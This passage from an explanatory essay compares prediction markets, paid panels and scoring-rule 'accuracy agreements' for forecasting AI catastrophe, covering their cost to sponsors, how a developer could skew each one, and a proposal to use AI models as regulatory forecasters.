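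An accuracy agreement is somewhere between a panel and a market. The client offers a contract that pays according to a scoring rule, and forecasting teams bid for it. Suppose the contract uses the logarithmic rule with b = $242,000, and a team expects its research to be as informative as the traders' research in the earlier example, which would move an estimate of 5% to either 17% or 1%. The team would receive about $10,300 on average. If the research costs $6,000, the team can bid up to $4,300. Competition between teams therefore returns some of the subsidy to the client, which doesn't happen in an LMSR market.

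The table compares the three for the billion-dollar question. The panel's size and pay are only an illustration.

| Method | Cost to the sponsor | How a developer could lower the estimate from 5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market, b = $242,000 | At most $48,000 on average, with a reserve of $725,000 | Stake $389,000 and lose $10,000 on average, if nobody corrects the price |
| Panel of 20 people paid $2,000 each | $40,000 | Influence enough members to change the median |
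| Accuracy agreement, b = $242,000 | About $6,000 on average, with a reserve of $725,000 | Outbid the honest teams and lose about $10,000 on average from the false report |

An accuracy agreement is the cheapest of these, but if a developer or its agent wins the contract, nobody else can correct the estimate, so the client would have to choose carefully who may bid. The agreement would also have the same long wait as a market and the same problem with extinction.

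Panels can be cheaper still when they answer many questions at once. A Metaculus employee, commenting on the proposal by Fradkin and colleagues, describes a tournament on AI and employment with a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid forecasters. Putting $1 million into each of 100 Polymarket questions would take $100 million, enough to fund many such tournaments. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* itself concludes that giving money to forecasting organisations would be more efficient.

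Bribing one member of a panel has little effect on its median estimate. The greater danger is a sponsor that chooses sympathetic members or asks leading questions. An open market lets people who disagree bet against the estimate, although anyone who bet on extinction couldn't profit from being right.

AI systems might eventually do some of the panel's work. Abaluck proposes that regulators use several AI models to forecast disasters. The models would have access to each company's code and research notes, including confidential evidence that employees might be afraid to trade on, but could release only probabilities and sealed explanations. By his analysis, however, the best AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026 were about as accurate as the median member of the public in an earlier forecasting test, and worse than the best human forecasters. He would therefore test the models on events that settle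 quickly, and add estimates from proven human forecasters until the models were as accurate as they are.
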